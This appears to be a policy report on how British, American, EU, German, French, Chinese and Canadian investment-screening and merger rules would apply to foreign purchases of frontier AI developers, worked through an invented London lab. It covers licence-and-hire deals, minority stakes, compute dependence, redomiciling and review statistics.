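In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes as requiring licences to export advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced models. The department later decided not to enforce the rule, but it "remains codified and legally in effect", according to Pillsbury, a law firm. The rule's text, issued by the department's export control bureau, BIS, places the licence requirement for weights under the section on regional stability.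 Technology on the Commerce list for that reason is a critical technology for CFIUS. The weights covered by the unenforced rule therefore seem to count, though a buyer's lawyers could reasonably dispute this.

The rule's threshold is 10^26 training operations. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that the rule exempts models whose weights are publicly available, and closed models less powerful than the most powerful open model. The London lab's model was trained with half the threshold number of operations, so its weights would not be a critical technology on this ground.

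The definition also decides whether a buyer must file. eCFR's *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations* requires a filing in two cases. In the first, a foreign government has a substantial interest in the buyer, and the buyer acquires a substantial interest in a US business that deals in critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. In the second, the US business makes or develops a critical technology that it would need a licence to export to the buyer or to one of the buyer's large shareholders. A 2020 U.S. government rule introduced this licence test to replace one based on a list of industries. In one of the regulation's examples, the buyer must file because the technology needs a licence for the home country of a 25 per cent shareholder, even though it needs none for the buyer's own country.

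Under the regulation, only three exceptions to export licensing affect the duty to file, and the Diffusion Rule's exception for companies from allied countries is not one of them. A Japanese company buying an American developer of very large models might therefore have to file even if the developer could legally send it the weights without applying for a licence.

Buyers must file at least 30 days before closing. The maximum penalty for not filing is $5 million or the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to Mondaq's *Treasury Finalizes Rule Increasing CFIUS Penalties and Expanding Enforcement Powers*. A short declaration gets an answer within 30 days. A full notice starts a review of up to 45 days. If necessary, an investigation of up to 45 more days follows, before any decision by the President.

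The Gulf fund probably doesn't have to file for the London lab deal, unless the California office holds sensitive data about Americans or works on some other controlled technology. But it would have a strong reason to file voluntarily, because American law sets no time limit for reviewing a deal that nobody reported. The US government reviewed ByteDance's purchase of Musical.ly after the deal had closed.

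Officials are also better equipped to find such deals. The Federal Register's *Penalty Provisions, Provision of Information, Negotiation of Mitigation Agreements, and Other Procedures* (2024) sets out a Treasury rule in force since 26 December 2024. CFIUS can now ask the parties to an unreported deal about its security risks, as well as whether the law covers it. It can also question others, such as banks and underwriters, and use a subpoena if necessary. One commenter objected that companies outside CFIUS's jurisdiction would have to answer. The Treasury replied that CFIUS asks only when it has found that a deal may be covered and may raise security concerns.

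American policy in 2025 and 2026 has moved towards easier treatment of trusted investors. In February 2026 the Treasury asked for comments on a "Known Investor Program", a fast track for foreign investors who meet strict conditions, according to Sidley's *U.S. Treasury Publishes Its Proposal for a “Fast Track” CFIUS Known Investor* (2026). At the same time, under the administration's America First Investment Policy, officials are to consider wider powers over greenfield investments, in which a foreign company sets up a new operation instead of buying one, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026). A foreign developer that opened a laboratory in California and recruited staff there would be making a greenfield investment.

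### The European Union, Germany and France

National governments make the screening decisions in the European Union. Jones Day's *Foreign Investment Screening in the EU* (2026) reports that all 27 member states have a screening law and that Cyprus adopted the last one in April 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386* (2026) sets a common minimum that these laws must meet from 17 January 2028. Until then, the 2019 EU regulation applies, which sets up cooperation between governments but does not require any of them to screen AI companies.

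The new regulation deals with frontier AI more directly than the British or American rules do. Governments must require prior approval when a foreign investor buys into a company that researches or develops either of two kinds of general-purpose AI model. The first kind is suitable for developing space or defence applications. The second is a model "with systemic risk", a term from the EU's AI Act, which presumes such risk when training took more than 10^25 operations. The London lab's model took five times that many, so it is of the second kind, although it falls short of the American threshold.

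The regulation protects companies established under the law of a member state. The lab's Berlin subsidiary is one, so Germany will have to require approval for deals like these two. If the 20 researchers worked for a branch of the London company instead, the EU minimum would not apply. Even the subsidiary may not be covered, because the regulation refers to "lasting and direct links" between investor and target, and both bidders would acquire the Berlin company only through its British parent. But member states can go beyond the minimum, and German law already covers indirect purchases.

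Under the new rules, a first review can last at most 45 calendar days. If a buyer should have asked for approval and didn't, the government can examine the deal for at least 24 months after it closes. For deals that need no prior approval, the period is at least 15 months and at most five years. Other governments and the European Commission can comment on a case, and the host government must take their views into account when it decides. The regulation also covers foreign investors who buy through a subsidiary inside the EU. Its preamble mentions "leverage resulting from supplier relationships" as one way investors gain influence without a controlling stake. A cloud company that held a small stake in a developer and supplied most of its computing power might well have such leverage.

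Germany's current list, which dates from 2021, covers developers of products that use AI to solve particular problems, can improve their own algorithms, and could be used for certain harmful ends. Those ends include automated cyber attacks, imitating people to spread disinformation, and surveillance of speech, faces or movements. Unlike the British schedule, which depends on what a company's work is for, the German list depends on what the product could do. A general-purpose model can do several of the things listed, so both bidders should expect to notify the economics ministry about a 20-person office.

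Germany requires buyers from outside the EU and the European Free Trade Association to report a purchase of 20 per cent or more of the votes in an AI company. The ministry has two months to decide whether to open a full examination, which takes up to four months, or longer in difficult cases. It can open an examination of an unreported deal up to five years after signing. Managers who complete a reportable purchase or give the buyer sensitive information before approval risk up to five years in prison.

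French law names AI as a critical technology but covers research on it only when the results are meant for a sensitive activity, such as defence or running essential services. A buyer from outside the EU needs approval to take control of a French company or to hold more than 25 per cent of its votes, or 10 per cent if the company is publicly listed. The economy ministry has 30 working days for a first decision and 45 more for a full review. A purchase without approval is void, and the fine can reach twice the amount invested. The London lab has no French company or branch, so France has no power over either offer, even if thousands of French customers use the model.

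According to the European Commission's *EU strengthens its foreign investment screening framework* (2026), member states have 18 months to bring their laws into line with the framework. Germany will have to add the AI Act's categories to its list, and France will have to cover the largest models even when their developers don't intend them for a sensitive customer.

### China and Canada

China issued its Measures for the Security Review of Foreign Investment in December 2020, and they took effect the following month. They cover direct and indirect foreign investment in China, including new projects and purchases of shares or assets. In the defence industry, investors must report a deal of any size before closing. In a longer list of other fields, they must report it if they would gain actual control. The list includes important information technology and "key technologies", but it does not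 mention AI or define which technologies are key.

An investor has actual control if it holds at least half the shares, or a smaller stake with enough votes to significantly influence the company's decisions. Any other arrangement that gives it significant influence over operations, staff, finances or technology also counts. Officials have 15 working days to decide whether to review a deal, 30 for a general review and 60 for a special review, which they can extend. The Measures set no fines, but if investors refuse to report a deal, the government can order them to sell what they acquired and restore the situation before the deal. China's Foreign Investment Law makes review decisions final, so the parties cannot challenge them in court.

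The London lab has no staff, company or assets in China, so the Measures shouldn't apply. The same seemed true of much of Manus's business by the time Meta bought it. If the lab's founders had begun their research at a Chinese company, their lawyers couldn't rule out an order from Beijing.

The Investment Canada Act lets ministers review foreign investments of any size, including minority stakes, for harm to national security. The business must have a place of operations, employees or assets in Canada, so neither offer for the lab qualifies. The government's published guidelines list AI as a sensitive technology, so investors know what to expect, but the listing doesn't require them to file. Ministers usually have 45 days after a notification to begin a review, or five years for a minority investment that nobody reports.

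Canada tightened the Act in 2024 to require investors to file before closing in sectors that the government would name by regulation, with a penalty of up to C$500,000 for failing to do so. In March 2025 ministers added economic security to the factors in their guidelines, including the risk that an investment would tie a Canadian business too closely to a foreign economy. This addresses the worry about a friendly buyer more directly than most screening rules do, because Canada's economy is most deeply integrated with that of the United States.

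### Why merger law missed young AI companies

Legislators limited merger law to companies with large sales so that regulators would not have to examine thousands of harmless deals. They assumed that a business with few sales had little effect on its market. That assumption fails for an AI lab, which can spend years on research before it sells anything. Buyers pay for its staff and for what it may build later.

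In 2014 Britain's competition authority could review a merger if the target's British turnover was above £70 million, or if the two companies together supplied at least a quarter of some product or service and the deal increased their share. DeepMind had almost nothing on sale. Its European turnover was also far below the €250 million threshold that had brought General Electric and Honeywell under EU review, and the €100 million threshold in an alternative EU test with further conditions.

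Low sales also meant that British ministers could not intervene in Google's offer on security grounds. Before the NSI Act, they could generally do so only if a purchase met the tests of merger law, with an exception for certain defence contractors. In July 2020 ministers cut the turnover threshold for AI companies to £1 million, as a stopgap until the new Act was ready.

Legislators have since closed part of the gap in merger law too. Since January 2025, the British authority has been able to review a deal regardless of the target's sales if one party supplies at least a third of some product or service in Britain and has British turnover above £350 million. The target needs only some connection with the country. Britain also requires certain dominant digital companies to report purchases worth £25 million or more. Google became one of these companies in October 2025, so it would have to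 report buying the London lab, but most other American buyers would not.

Germany has used the price of a deal as an alternative test since 2017. A buyer may have to notify the German competition office if it pays more than €400 million for a company with substantial operations in the country, even when the company sells little there. Both offers for the lab, at £3 billion, are well above that threshold, but it is debatable whether 20 researchers there count as substantial operations. The European Commission cannot review the merger on its own initiative, because the lab's sales are far below the EU thresholds. Germany could refer the case to the Commission if German merger law applied. The EU's highest court ruled in 2024 that a country cannot refer a merger over which it has no power under its own law.

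Whether American merger law covers a deal also depends first on the price, but the law exempts purchases of foreign companies that have little property and few sales in the United States. A purchase of the London lab would probably be exempt.

### Filings for the London lab

The table applies the rules in force in late 2026 to the two offers.

| Authority | American company's offer | Gulf state fund's offer |
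|---|---|---|
| British ministers, under the NSI Act | Buyer must notify if the lab's work has a listed purpose; ministers may call in the deal either way | The same |
| CFIUS | Cannot review it | May review it; filing is probably voluntary |
| German economics ministry | Buyer should expect to notify | The same |
| British competition authority | May review it if the buyer is dominant in a British market; Google would have to report it | May review it only if the fund's companies are dominant in a British market |
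| German competition office | Buyer must notify if its German sales are large enough and the Berlin work is substantial | The same |
| European Commission | May comment on security; may review the merger only if Germany refers it | The same |
| France and Canada | Cannot review it | The same |
| China | Cannot review it, unless the lab's technology has Chinese origins | The same |

The British decision matters most for the American offer, since no other security authority has power over the lab's main office. Germany could forbid the purchase of the Berlin subsidiary, but the lab could close that office or sell it separately and go ahead with the sale. The Gulf fund would have more to fear from Washington, because losing the California staff might also mean losing access to American partners and customers.

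Britain can use its call-in power to review both offers. The gap in the mandatory list affects only timing, because officials have to learn of the deal some other way if the buyer decides it has no duty to notify. They are unlikely to miss a £3 billion offer, but a small investor could easily gain influence over a little-known lab without their noticing. Some arrangements, such as licensing a lab's technology and hiring its staff, are harder to fit under these tests than a purchase of shares.

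### The 2014 DeepMind sale under the current British test

British ministers cannot use the NSI Act to reopen Google's purchase of DeepMind. According to UK government guidance, acquisitions completed before 12 November 2020 are exempt, and Google completed its purchase more than six years earlier.

If Google bought DeepMind today, most of the test would be easy to apply. DeepMind was a British company doing AI research in London, and Google bought all of it. Neither DeepMind's tiny revenue nor Google's nationality would matter.

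The three purposes in the schedule would be harder to apply. DeepMind's Atari program worked from the images on the screen and had to recognise the objects in a game to play it, but recognising them was not the purpose of the research. The founders wanted to build general intelligence, which isn't on the list. Reinforcement learning is useful in robotics, and evidence that DeepMind was working on robots would bring it within the schedule. Without that evidence, Google could reasonably argue that it had no duty to notify. The planned amendments would remove that argument, because DeepMind was creating AI systems.

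Ministers could still call in the sale if they reasonably suspected a risk to national security. In 2014, that suspicion would have been hard to justify for a games-playing program and an American buyer. Officials today would know far more about what such research can lead to, but ministers would probably rate Google a low risk and would most likely clear the sale within the first 30 working days.

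Clearance would also have ended the government's role. The Act applies when someone gains control of a company or an asset. The 2023 merger with Google Brain and the 2026 transfer of daily management to California changed who ran the research, but Google owned DeepMind throughout. Ministers could have examined a transfer of DeepMind's shares or technology between companies in the group, but they had no power to review a new reporting line. The new EU regulation also excludes internal restructurings, unless they add a new company from outside the EU to the chain of ownership. A British government would have had to attach conditions to the sale in 2014 to keep a say over those later changes.

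## Spotting deals arranged outside the review

A foreign company can get much of what it wants from an AI developer without buying it. A licence, a small shareholding, a supply contract or a set of job offers may be enough. Some of these arrangements fall outside investment screening, and ministers could examine others only if they learn of them in time.

### Licence-and-hire deals

In a licence-and-hire deal, a company pays for the right to use a developer's technology and hires its key staff, while the developer's shares stay with their existing owners. The developer can pass the fee on to its investors, who then receive about as much as they would from a sale. The developer keeps its name and intellectual property but may lose most of the people who could improve the technology.

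In March 2024, Microsoft made a deal of this kind with Inflection, an American developer led by DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, for a reported $650 million. According to *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, Microsoft hired almost all of the team and took a non-exclusive licence, which left Inflection free to license the same technology to others. Inflection and its shareholders accepted a payment to give up any legal claims over the hiring. Microsoft also agreed to lend some of its new employees back to Inflection for a while to help their replacements.

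In August 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion for a non-exclusive licence from Character.AI, a chatbot company, and hired its two founders and about 30 of its 130 employees. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed the technology of Groq, which designs chips for running AI models, and hired its founder and its president. Early reports put the price at $20 billion, but Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) gives $17 billion.

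All three deals were between American companies, so CFIUS had no foreign buyer to review. Competition authorities examined them instead, and their reasoning suggests how regulators would treat the same arrangement with a foreign buyer.

*AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026), a note by the law firm Mintz, explains that American merger law requires companies to report large acquisitions of "assets or stock". In a licence-and-hire deal, the buyer need not take stock, and the employees it hires are not property. Lawyers generally treat an exclusive licence as an asset under this law, but a non-exclusive one as an ordinary contract. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said in January 2026 that the agency was looking closely at such deals, but that no single rule could determine when hiring becomes an acquisition.

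American authorities have a rule against evasion. In a letter to Nvidia, Senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) cite a regulation under which officials disregard any device that companies use "for the purpose of avoiding" a filing, and judge the deal by its substance. The Justice Department began investigating the Groq deal soon after the announcement. It could fine Nvidia but is unlikely to seek to reverse the deal, according to a New York Times report that Reuters summarised.

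The British authority, the CMA, did not need to prove a purpose. Its powers cover a merger of two "enterprises", and the law defines an enterprise as the activities of a business, or part of them, rather than as a legal entity. Microsoft argued that it had acquired only "bare assets", meaning things any company could get by hiring people and buying equipment. It pointed out that employees had resigned one by one, that no minimum number had to accept, and that Inflection still owned its chatbot, Pi. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had gained more than it could have by recruiting on the open market, because a team that already worked together could carry on Inflection's plans inside its new employer. It also considered that a team with its know-how could be an enterprise even without a licence, because AI technology quickly goes out of date without the people who develop it. It then cleared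 the deal because Pi had too few users for its loss to harm competition.

Germany's competition office also said in the Inflection case that taking over employees can count as a merger, though it had no power to review the deal because Inflection did too little business in Germany. Legal scholars disagree about how broadly this applies, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Hire And Higher*. In an earlier case outside AI, the German office stopped the ticket company CTS Eventim from buying Four Artists, a concert agency. CTS Eventim then set up a new business and quickly hired most of the agency's staff, which the office found was not a merger. Blocking only the purchase of shares can therefore leave the buyer free to recruit the team.

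An official can often recognise a licence-and-hire deal by comparing the fee with the value of what remains. *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* (Dina, 2026) reports that investors including Nvidia valued Groq at $3.5 billion in August 2026, eight months after Nvidia's payment. Nvidia had paid several times as much for the licence and the staff. A non-exclusive licence should normally cost less than the company that owns the technology, so a fee this high suggests the buyer was mostly paying for the people. Other signs are a promise not to sue over the hiring and an agreement to lend staff back.

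### Cross-border versions

Licence-and-hire deals across borders are rarer, and the clearest example involves a chip designer. BetaKit's *American chip giant AMD to acquire Untether AI team* reported that in June 2025 the American chipmaker took on the engineers of Untether AI, a Toronto company, which shut down and stopped supporting its products. CRN's *AMD Acquires Team Behind AI Chip Startup Untether AI* quotes AMD as saying it had signed "a strategic agreement to acquire a talented team". Canadian ministers can review the purchase of part of a business with staff in Canada, so a deal like this may be within their powers. They would have had much less to review if the engineers had simply resigned and applied to AMD.

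Nvidia's August 2026 deal with Poolside, which trains models that write software, is partly cross-border. Yang of the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn reports that Poolside has offices in the United States and Paris and concentrates on government and defence work. Nvidia agreed to pay $6 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the software that Poolside uses to build its models, and to offer jobs to 109 Poolside employees. It is also investing $1 billion in the remaining company, at a valuation of $12 billion before the investment. Dina reports that Poolside told its investors this was "not an acquisition" and that its three founders are staying. The remaining company looks much more like a working business than Groq does.

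France could have authority to review a deal like this if the Paris staff worked for a French company. French screening covers the purchase of a branch of a company's activity as well as its shares, and defence software is a sensitive field. Lawyers could dispute whether a licence and some job offers transfer a branch of activity. Wilson Sonsini's *How to Approach Rising Foreign Direct Investment Hurdles* notes that even an ordinary takeover of one American company by another can now require foreign approval because of a subsidiary abroad.

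The NSI Act deals with licences more directly. Ministers can call in a deal when someone gains the right to use a qualifying asset, or to use it more than before, so a non-exclusive licence is enough. In 2022 they used this power to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. But buyers don't have to notify the government of asset deals, even in the 17 sensitive areas, so ministers have to find unreported deals themselves.

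European competition officials have begun to look for these deals. Reuters' *Big Tech's acquihire deals face regulatory scrutiny, outgoing EU antitrust official says* (2025) reports that the outgoing head of the European Commission's competition department said staff are part of a company's assets and hiring them can amount to a merger. Eight EU countries, including Italy, Sweden and Ireland, can call in mergers below their usual sales thresholds and refer them to the Commission. Italy did this when Nvidia bought Run:ai, an Israeli start-up with very low sales, according to Crowell & Moring's *One Year After Illumina/Grail*. The largest technology platforms must also tell the Commission about their acquisitions. *Rise in Big Tech deal submissions shows prevalence of AI transactions* (Boyce, 2026) reports that they disclosed 36 in the latest yearly count, more than double the previous year's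 number, and that the Commission remarked on how many involved AI and on the hiring of start-up teams. A security official could learn of a deal from such a list before anyone notifies it.

### Minority stakes without formal rights

Funds owned by Gulf states have invested in the three best-known American start-ups that train frontier models. Their individual contributions are often secret, but some amounts are public:

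- Anthropic: in March 2024 a company owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, agreed to pay about $500 million for Anthropic shares that had belonged to the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX. The Qatar Investment Authority joined a $13 billion funding round in September 2025. MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology fund, was one of the lead investors in a $30 billion round in February 2026.
- OpenAI: MGX joined a $6.6 billion round in October 2024.
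- xAI: MGX and the Qatari and Omani state funds joined a $6 billion round in December 2024. Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, invested $3 billion in early 2026.

The shares from FTX carried no voting rights. The terms of the later investments are mostly unpublished, but no Gulf fund is publicly known to hold a board seat at any of the three companies. A fund can invest billions of dollars without a CFIUS review if it gives up all the rights that would trigger one.

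In a July 2025 memo to staff, which WIRED obtained, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the influence that even a purely financial investor might gain. Anthropic had refused Saudi money the year before on security grounds. Amodei wrote that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest and that staying at the frontier would be much harder without it. He admitted that the investment would probably enrich dictators, but said that keeping every bad person from profiting was a "pretty difficult principle to run a business on". He wanted purely financial investors and still opposed building large data centres in the region. But he warned that the prospect of money in later rounds could give investors soft power, and that the largest sums might be hard to get without concessions. He proposed accepting money that came without conditions and refusing if the investors asked for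 more.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in making the investment look harmless, which makes the warning about soft power more credible. An investor with no votes can still refuse to join the next funding round. A refusal matters little if dozens of other funds want to invest, but a developer that is months from running out of cash may do what the investor wants without being asked.

An official therefore needs to know not just who the shareholders are, but also when the developer will next need money, who has promised it, and whether the same fund is a customer or is building data centres for the company. Side letters, which are private agreements between a company and one investor, may give that investor rights that the main contract excludes. British and Canadian ministers can examine small stakes more easily than CFIUS can, but they too would struggle to show influence that comes only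 from the developer's hope of future money.

### Dependence on a supplier of computing power

Training a frontier model costs more than most developers can pay from sales, so cloud companies often invest in them, partly by giving them credits to use the cloud companies' data centres. The developer gets computing capacity early, and much of the investment returns to the cloud company as revenue. As the developer's engineers adapt their code to the cloud company's chips and store their data on its machines, leaving becomes slow and expensive. The cloud company can then affect when the next model is trained and how large it is, even if it has no vote in the developer's decisions.

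Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI is the best-documented case, although both companies are American. *Open and shut*, an analysis by the law firm Macfarlanes, describes the terms as they stood in early 2025. Microsoft had a right of first refusal over new computing capacity, so OpenAI had to offer it the business before going to another supplier. Microsoft also had exclusive rights to run the service through which other companies' software used OpenAI's models, and a largely exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology. The British authority found that recent changes had made OpenAI less reliant on Microsoft, which "may reduce Microsoft's ability to use compute supply to exert pressure". Microsoft gave up the right of first refusal in October 2025.

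The CMA treated Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, in 2019, as giving Microsoft material influence over the company's policy. In March 2025, after more than a year of inquiry, the CMA decided that the partnership did not qualify for a merger investigation because Microsoft had not moved from influence to control since 2019 (*Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry*, 2023). The authority normally has four months to act after a completed merger becomes public, and that period had long passed for the original investment. Merger review starts from a particular event, such as the signing of a contract, but dependence on a supplier builds up over years, and each contract may look too minor to examine.

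The same relationship can cross a border, as it did in February 2024 when Microsoft invested €15 million in the French developer Mistral and agreed to supply it with computing power. The investment was tiny compared with the stakes in American developers, so any influence Microsoft gained would have come mainly from the supply contract. Mistral has since started to build its own data centres, which is the obvious way to avoid relying on one supplier.

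Officials can check supply contracts for exclusivity, minimum spending commitments, a right to match competing offers, and short notice periods for ending the service. They should also ask how long it would take to move a training run to another company's machines. British ministers could call in an investment that gave a supplier material influence over a developer, and the new EU regulation recognises leverage from supply relationships. Both regimes work best when the supplier also buys shares. An ordinary contract to rent computers would be hard to review under either regime, even if it provided all the developer's computing capacity.

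### Redomiciling before a sale

The owners of a developer can also make it appear to come from another country. They set up a parent company abroad, transfer the shares and intellectual property to it, move the managers and sell the new parent. Shumaker's *China Made Meta Give Back a $2 Billion Artificial Intelligence Acquisition* describes how lawyers could once assume that a company incorporated in Singapore was a matter for Singapore's regulators.

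Manus took most of these steps before its sale to Meta. It moved its headquarters to Singapore, adjusted its shareholdings and stopped offering services in China, according to JD Supra's *China's Regulatory Toolkit*. China still ordered the parties to undo the deal. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) describes this as probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign acquisition in China's AI sector.

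A founder who moves abroad to avoid one review may commit an export offence by doing so, if two Chinese lawyers quoted in Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026) are right. They considered whether Manus's technology was on China's list of restricted exports. Zhan Kai said that moving code to Singapore could prompt regulators to intervene even though Manus had not trained its own foundation model. Jason Jia pointed to the relocation and to cross-border data transfers, but expected difficulties with evidence.

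How much a company gains by moving depends on whether the host state's law applies based on where the company does business or where it is legally established. Under the NSI Act, ministers can examine the purchase of a foreign company if it carries on activities in Britain or supplies customers there. The Act would still cover a London lab with a new Singapore parent. It would also cover a lab that moved all its staff to Singapore but kept selling to British users, although an order in that case would be hard to enforce. Legal form matters more under the EU's new minimum rules, because they protect only companies established under a member state's law.

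Chinese founders have strong commercial reasons to leave China. American investors face legal limits on funding Chinese AI companies, foreign customers may distrust a supplier in Beijing, and the best American models and chips are hard to obtain in China. A move years before any sale, with real offices and new research abroad, is probably a business decision. Officials have more reason to be suspicious if, within a few months, the founders move the intellectual property at a low price, buy out their Chinese investors and open talks with a foreign buyer.

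### Transfers without a deal

People can carry technology abroad by changing jobs. In late 2024 OpenAI hired three senior researchers from Google DeepMind's Zurich office and opened its own office in the city with them. Meta hired the same three about six months later. A team with years of shared experience changed employers twice without anyone buying a company or needing a licence. Trade secrets law forbids employees from taking files or confidential designs, but not from using their general skill. Contracts can delay a move to a competitor, though California does not enforce most of these clauses.

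Governments can restrict who works on sensitive technology through visas, security vetting and rules on deemed exports, which cover giving controlled technology to foreigners inside the country. Khawam and Schnabel (2026), in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, argue for vetting foreign researchers according to risk rather than excluding them from American labs. Excluding them could also harm security, because they might join a rival's lab instead. A democracy can do little to stop its own citizens from emigrating. Officials can watch for several resignations from one team, especially after a failed takeover, but they may have to respond by offering better pay and more computing power at home.

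Publishing a model's weights makes them available to every country at once, and investment screening does not apply because nobody acquires a company or an exclusive right. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some linked to the military, had adapted one of Meta's published Llama models for military use. Meta's licence prohibited this, but the company had no practical way to enforce it. A government worried that a friendly country could cut off its access may welcome publication, since its own engineers can run the model whatever the developer does.

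A company can train its own model to imitate a rival's without obtaining the rival's weights or staff. In this method, called distillation, it sends the rival's model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The developer of the original model is better placed than any government to notice distillation, because it can see many accounts sending similar questions in a coordinated way. It can close those accounts and limit access by country. The copied model will usually lack some of the original's abilities, but its maker avoids much of the cost of research.

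### Ordinary reasons for these arrangements

AMD's two Toronto deals suggest that an unusual deal structure is not always an attempt to avoid review. In 2025, AMD hired Untether's team without buying a working business. Untether was closing, and AMD may not have wanted its products or debts. In August 2026, AMD agreed to buy Taalas, another Toronto designer of AI chips, outright (AMD, 2026). It probably would not have chosen a full purchase if it were trying to avoid Canadian officials.

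Microsoft gave a similar explanation for the Inflection deal. It already had a chatbot, Copilot, and said it had no use for Inflection's chatbot, Pi, or its users. The CMA found that internal documents supported this "to an extent" but also showed other motives. Engineers are entitled to change jobs, most small shareholders want a return without running the company, and licences and cloud contracts are everyday business. If governments examined every such arrangement, officials would have little time for the few that matter, and young developers would find it harder to raise money.

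Motives are also hard to prove, so a rule that depends on them is weak. The American regulation on avoiding merger filings requires officials to show what the parties intended, and a well-advised buyer will have written down a commercial reason. The CMA's test depends instead on what the buyer ends up with, and the NSI Act similarly lets ministers call in a licence or a small stake without accusing anyone of evasion. Much of the apparent gap in the law is therefore a lack of information.

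### Three versions of the London deal

Suppose the American company drops its £3 billion offer for the invented London lab and instead pays about £750 million for 24.9 per cent of the shares. It also becomes the lab's only supplier of computing power for five years. The stake is just below the 25 per cent threshold at which a buyer may have to notify the British government. Changing the lab's articles requires 75 per cent of the votes cast at a shareholder meeting, so a holder of 24.9 per cent can block a change if more than 0.4 per cent of the shares are not voted.

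In another version, the American company buys no shares. It pays for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to the weights and training code, and hires 60 of the 300 people in London, including everyone who leads the training of new models. The table compares the three deals and shows what CFIUS could do if the Gulf fund made them.

| | All the shares | 24.9 per cent and a computing contract | Licence and 60 hires |
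|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to notify British ministers | Yes, if the lab's work has a listed purpose | No | No |
| British call-in | Possible | Possible, if the buyer gains material influence | Possible for the licence; doubtful for the hires alone |
| Duty to notify Germany | Likely | Likely, because the threshold is 20 per cent | Unlikely, if the Berlin office is unaffected |
| CFIUS, American buyer | No power | No power | No power |
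| CFIUS, Gulf fund | May review | May review if the fund gains control, or certain rights over a sensitive US business | Probably no power, unless the deal takes in the California business or is a device to evade review |
| Buyer's practical position | Can make every decision | Can delay training and block major changes | Can train, change and release its own version |

The legal position differs greatly from one column to the next, but the buyer's practical position differs much less. With the stake, the lab's managers still decide when to release a model, but they cannot train the next one without the buyer's computers. With the licence, they keep full authority over the company, but it has lost the people who knew how to improve its main product. The buyer can release a modified version of that product on its own schedule and with its own safety tests.

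The licence may be worse for the host state than a purchase with conditions, because a copy of the weights leaves the lab's custody and ministers may not hear of it for months. Google would have to report the 24.9 per cent stake to the CMA, because Google's special duty to report share purchases starts at 15 per cent, but that duty would not cover a licence with job offers. The CMA could try to treat the 60 people as an enterprise. This would be harder to argue than it was with Inflection, where almost the whole team moved, and the deal would still have to meet one of the tests based on sales or market share.

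Britain's authority over the 60 people also depends on where they work afterwards. If they work in the buyer's London office, they remain within British jurisdiction, and Parliament could regulate the training and testing they do there. If they move to California, Britain loses that jurisdiction too, and no British screening law requires anyone to ask permission for the move.

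## How reviewers have ruled on AI deals so far

Governments allow most of the foreign purchases they review to go ahead unchanged. The known decisions on AI mostly concern chips, sensors and business software, and hardly any concern a company that trains general-purpose models.

### Britain's caseload

In the year to March 2026 the British government reviewed 1,220 notifications under the NSI Act and called in 54 of them, or 4.4 per cent, according to Bristows, a law firm. It also called in six deals that nobody had notified. The call-in rate has barely changed since 2023–24, although the number of notifications reviewed has grown by 44 per cent.

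Most deals called in for review go ahead without conditions. Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026* (2026), a law firm's summary of the official figures, counts 44 clearances after a call-in, four withdrawals and nine final orders. A final order is binding and can attach conditions to a deal, block it or unwind it. Only one of the nine blocked a deal, according to RUSI. It stopped Versarien, a British graphene company, from transferring assets to a joint venture with a Chinese partner. Ministers had blocked one deal the year before, none in 2023–24 and five in 2022–23.

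The figures for AI are limited. AI ranked fifth among the 17 sensitive areas for mandatory notifications in 2022–23 and dropped out of the top five in the next two years, according to Mondaq's *The year in review UK foreign direct investment regime set for reform*. Yet in 2024–25 it was the fifth most common area among called-in deals, according to Mondaq's *Developing trends from the latest annual report*, so officials seem to have called in AI deals more readily than deals in some areas with more notifications. AI does not appear on Travers Smith's list of the areas involved in the nine final orders of 2025–26. Five orders involved advanced materials, three data infrastructure, two military and dual-use goods, and one defence, with some orders counted twice.

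These rankings depend on how companies classify themselves, because a developer with military customers may file under defence. *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (Goodwin, 2026) expects the planned reforms to narrow mandatory notification for AI, which could also lower the AI count without any change in the deals.

Buyers linked to Britain were involved in 52 per cent of call-ins, more than those linked to any other country. The Act covers domestic buyers too, and one buyer can have links to several countries. Reviewers examine Chinese-linked buyers disproportionately often but do not usually stop them. These buyers were involved in about 14 of the 44 clearances, compared with three final orders and one withdrawal. American-linked buyers were involved in two final orders.

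### The American and European figures

CFIUS dealt with 347 filings in 2025, 140 of them short declarations and 207 full notices, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. It investigated 114 of the notices and cleared 15 after the companies signed agreements to reduce the risk.

In two cases, the President ordered the buyer to sell an American business. The businesses were probably Jupiter Systems, which makes video equipment for control rooms, and chip assets bought from Emcore. Both had Chinese-controlled buyers, and neither business trained AI models.

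CFIUS sorts its cases by standard industry codes, and none is specific to AI. A model developer could appear under software publishing, computer systems design or scientific research, and an AI chip designer could appear under semiconductors. Those categories accounted for 69 notices in 2025, about a third of all notices outside real estate, so they are too broad to show how many AI companies CFIUS reviewed.

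The American figures by country are also easy to misread because they include repeat filings. Chinese investors filed 33 notices in 2025, the most of any country, followed by investors from Japan with 23 and the United Arab Emirates with 18. When CFIUS counts each deal only once, Japan, the Emirates and Canada lead, so repeat filings explain much of the Chinese total. In deals for companies with critical technologies, Japan had 20 filings, while China and the Emirates had eight each.

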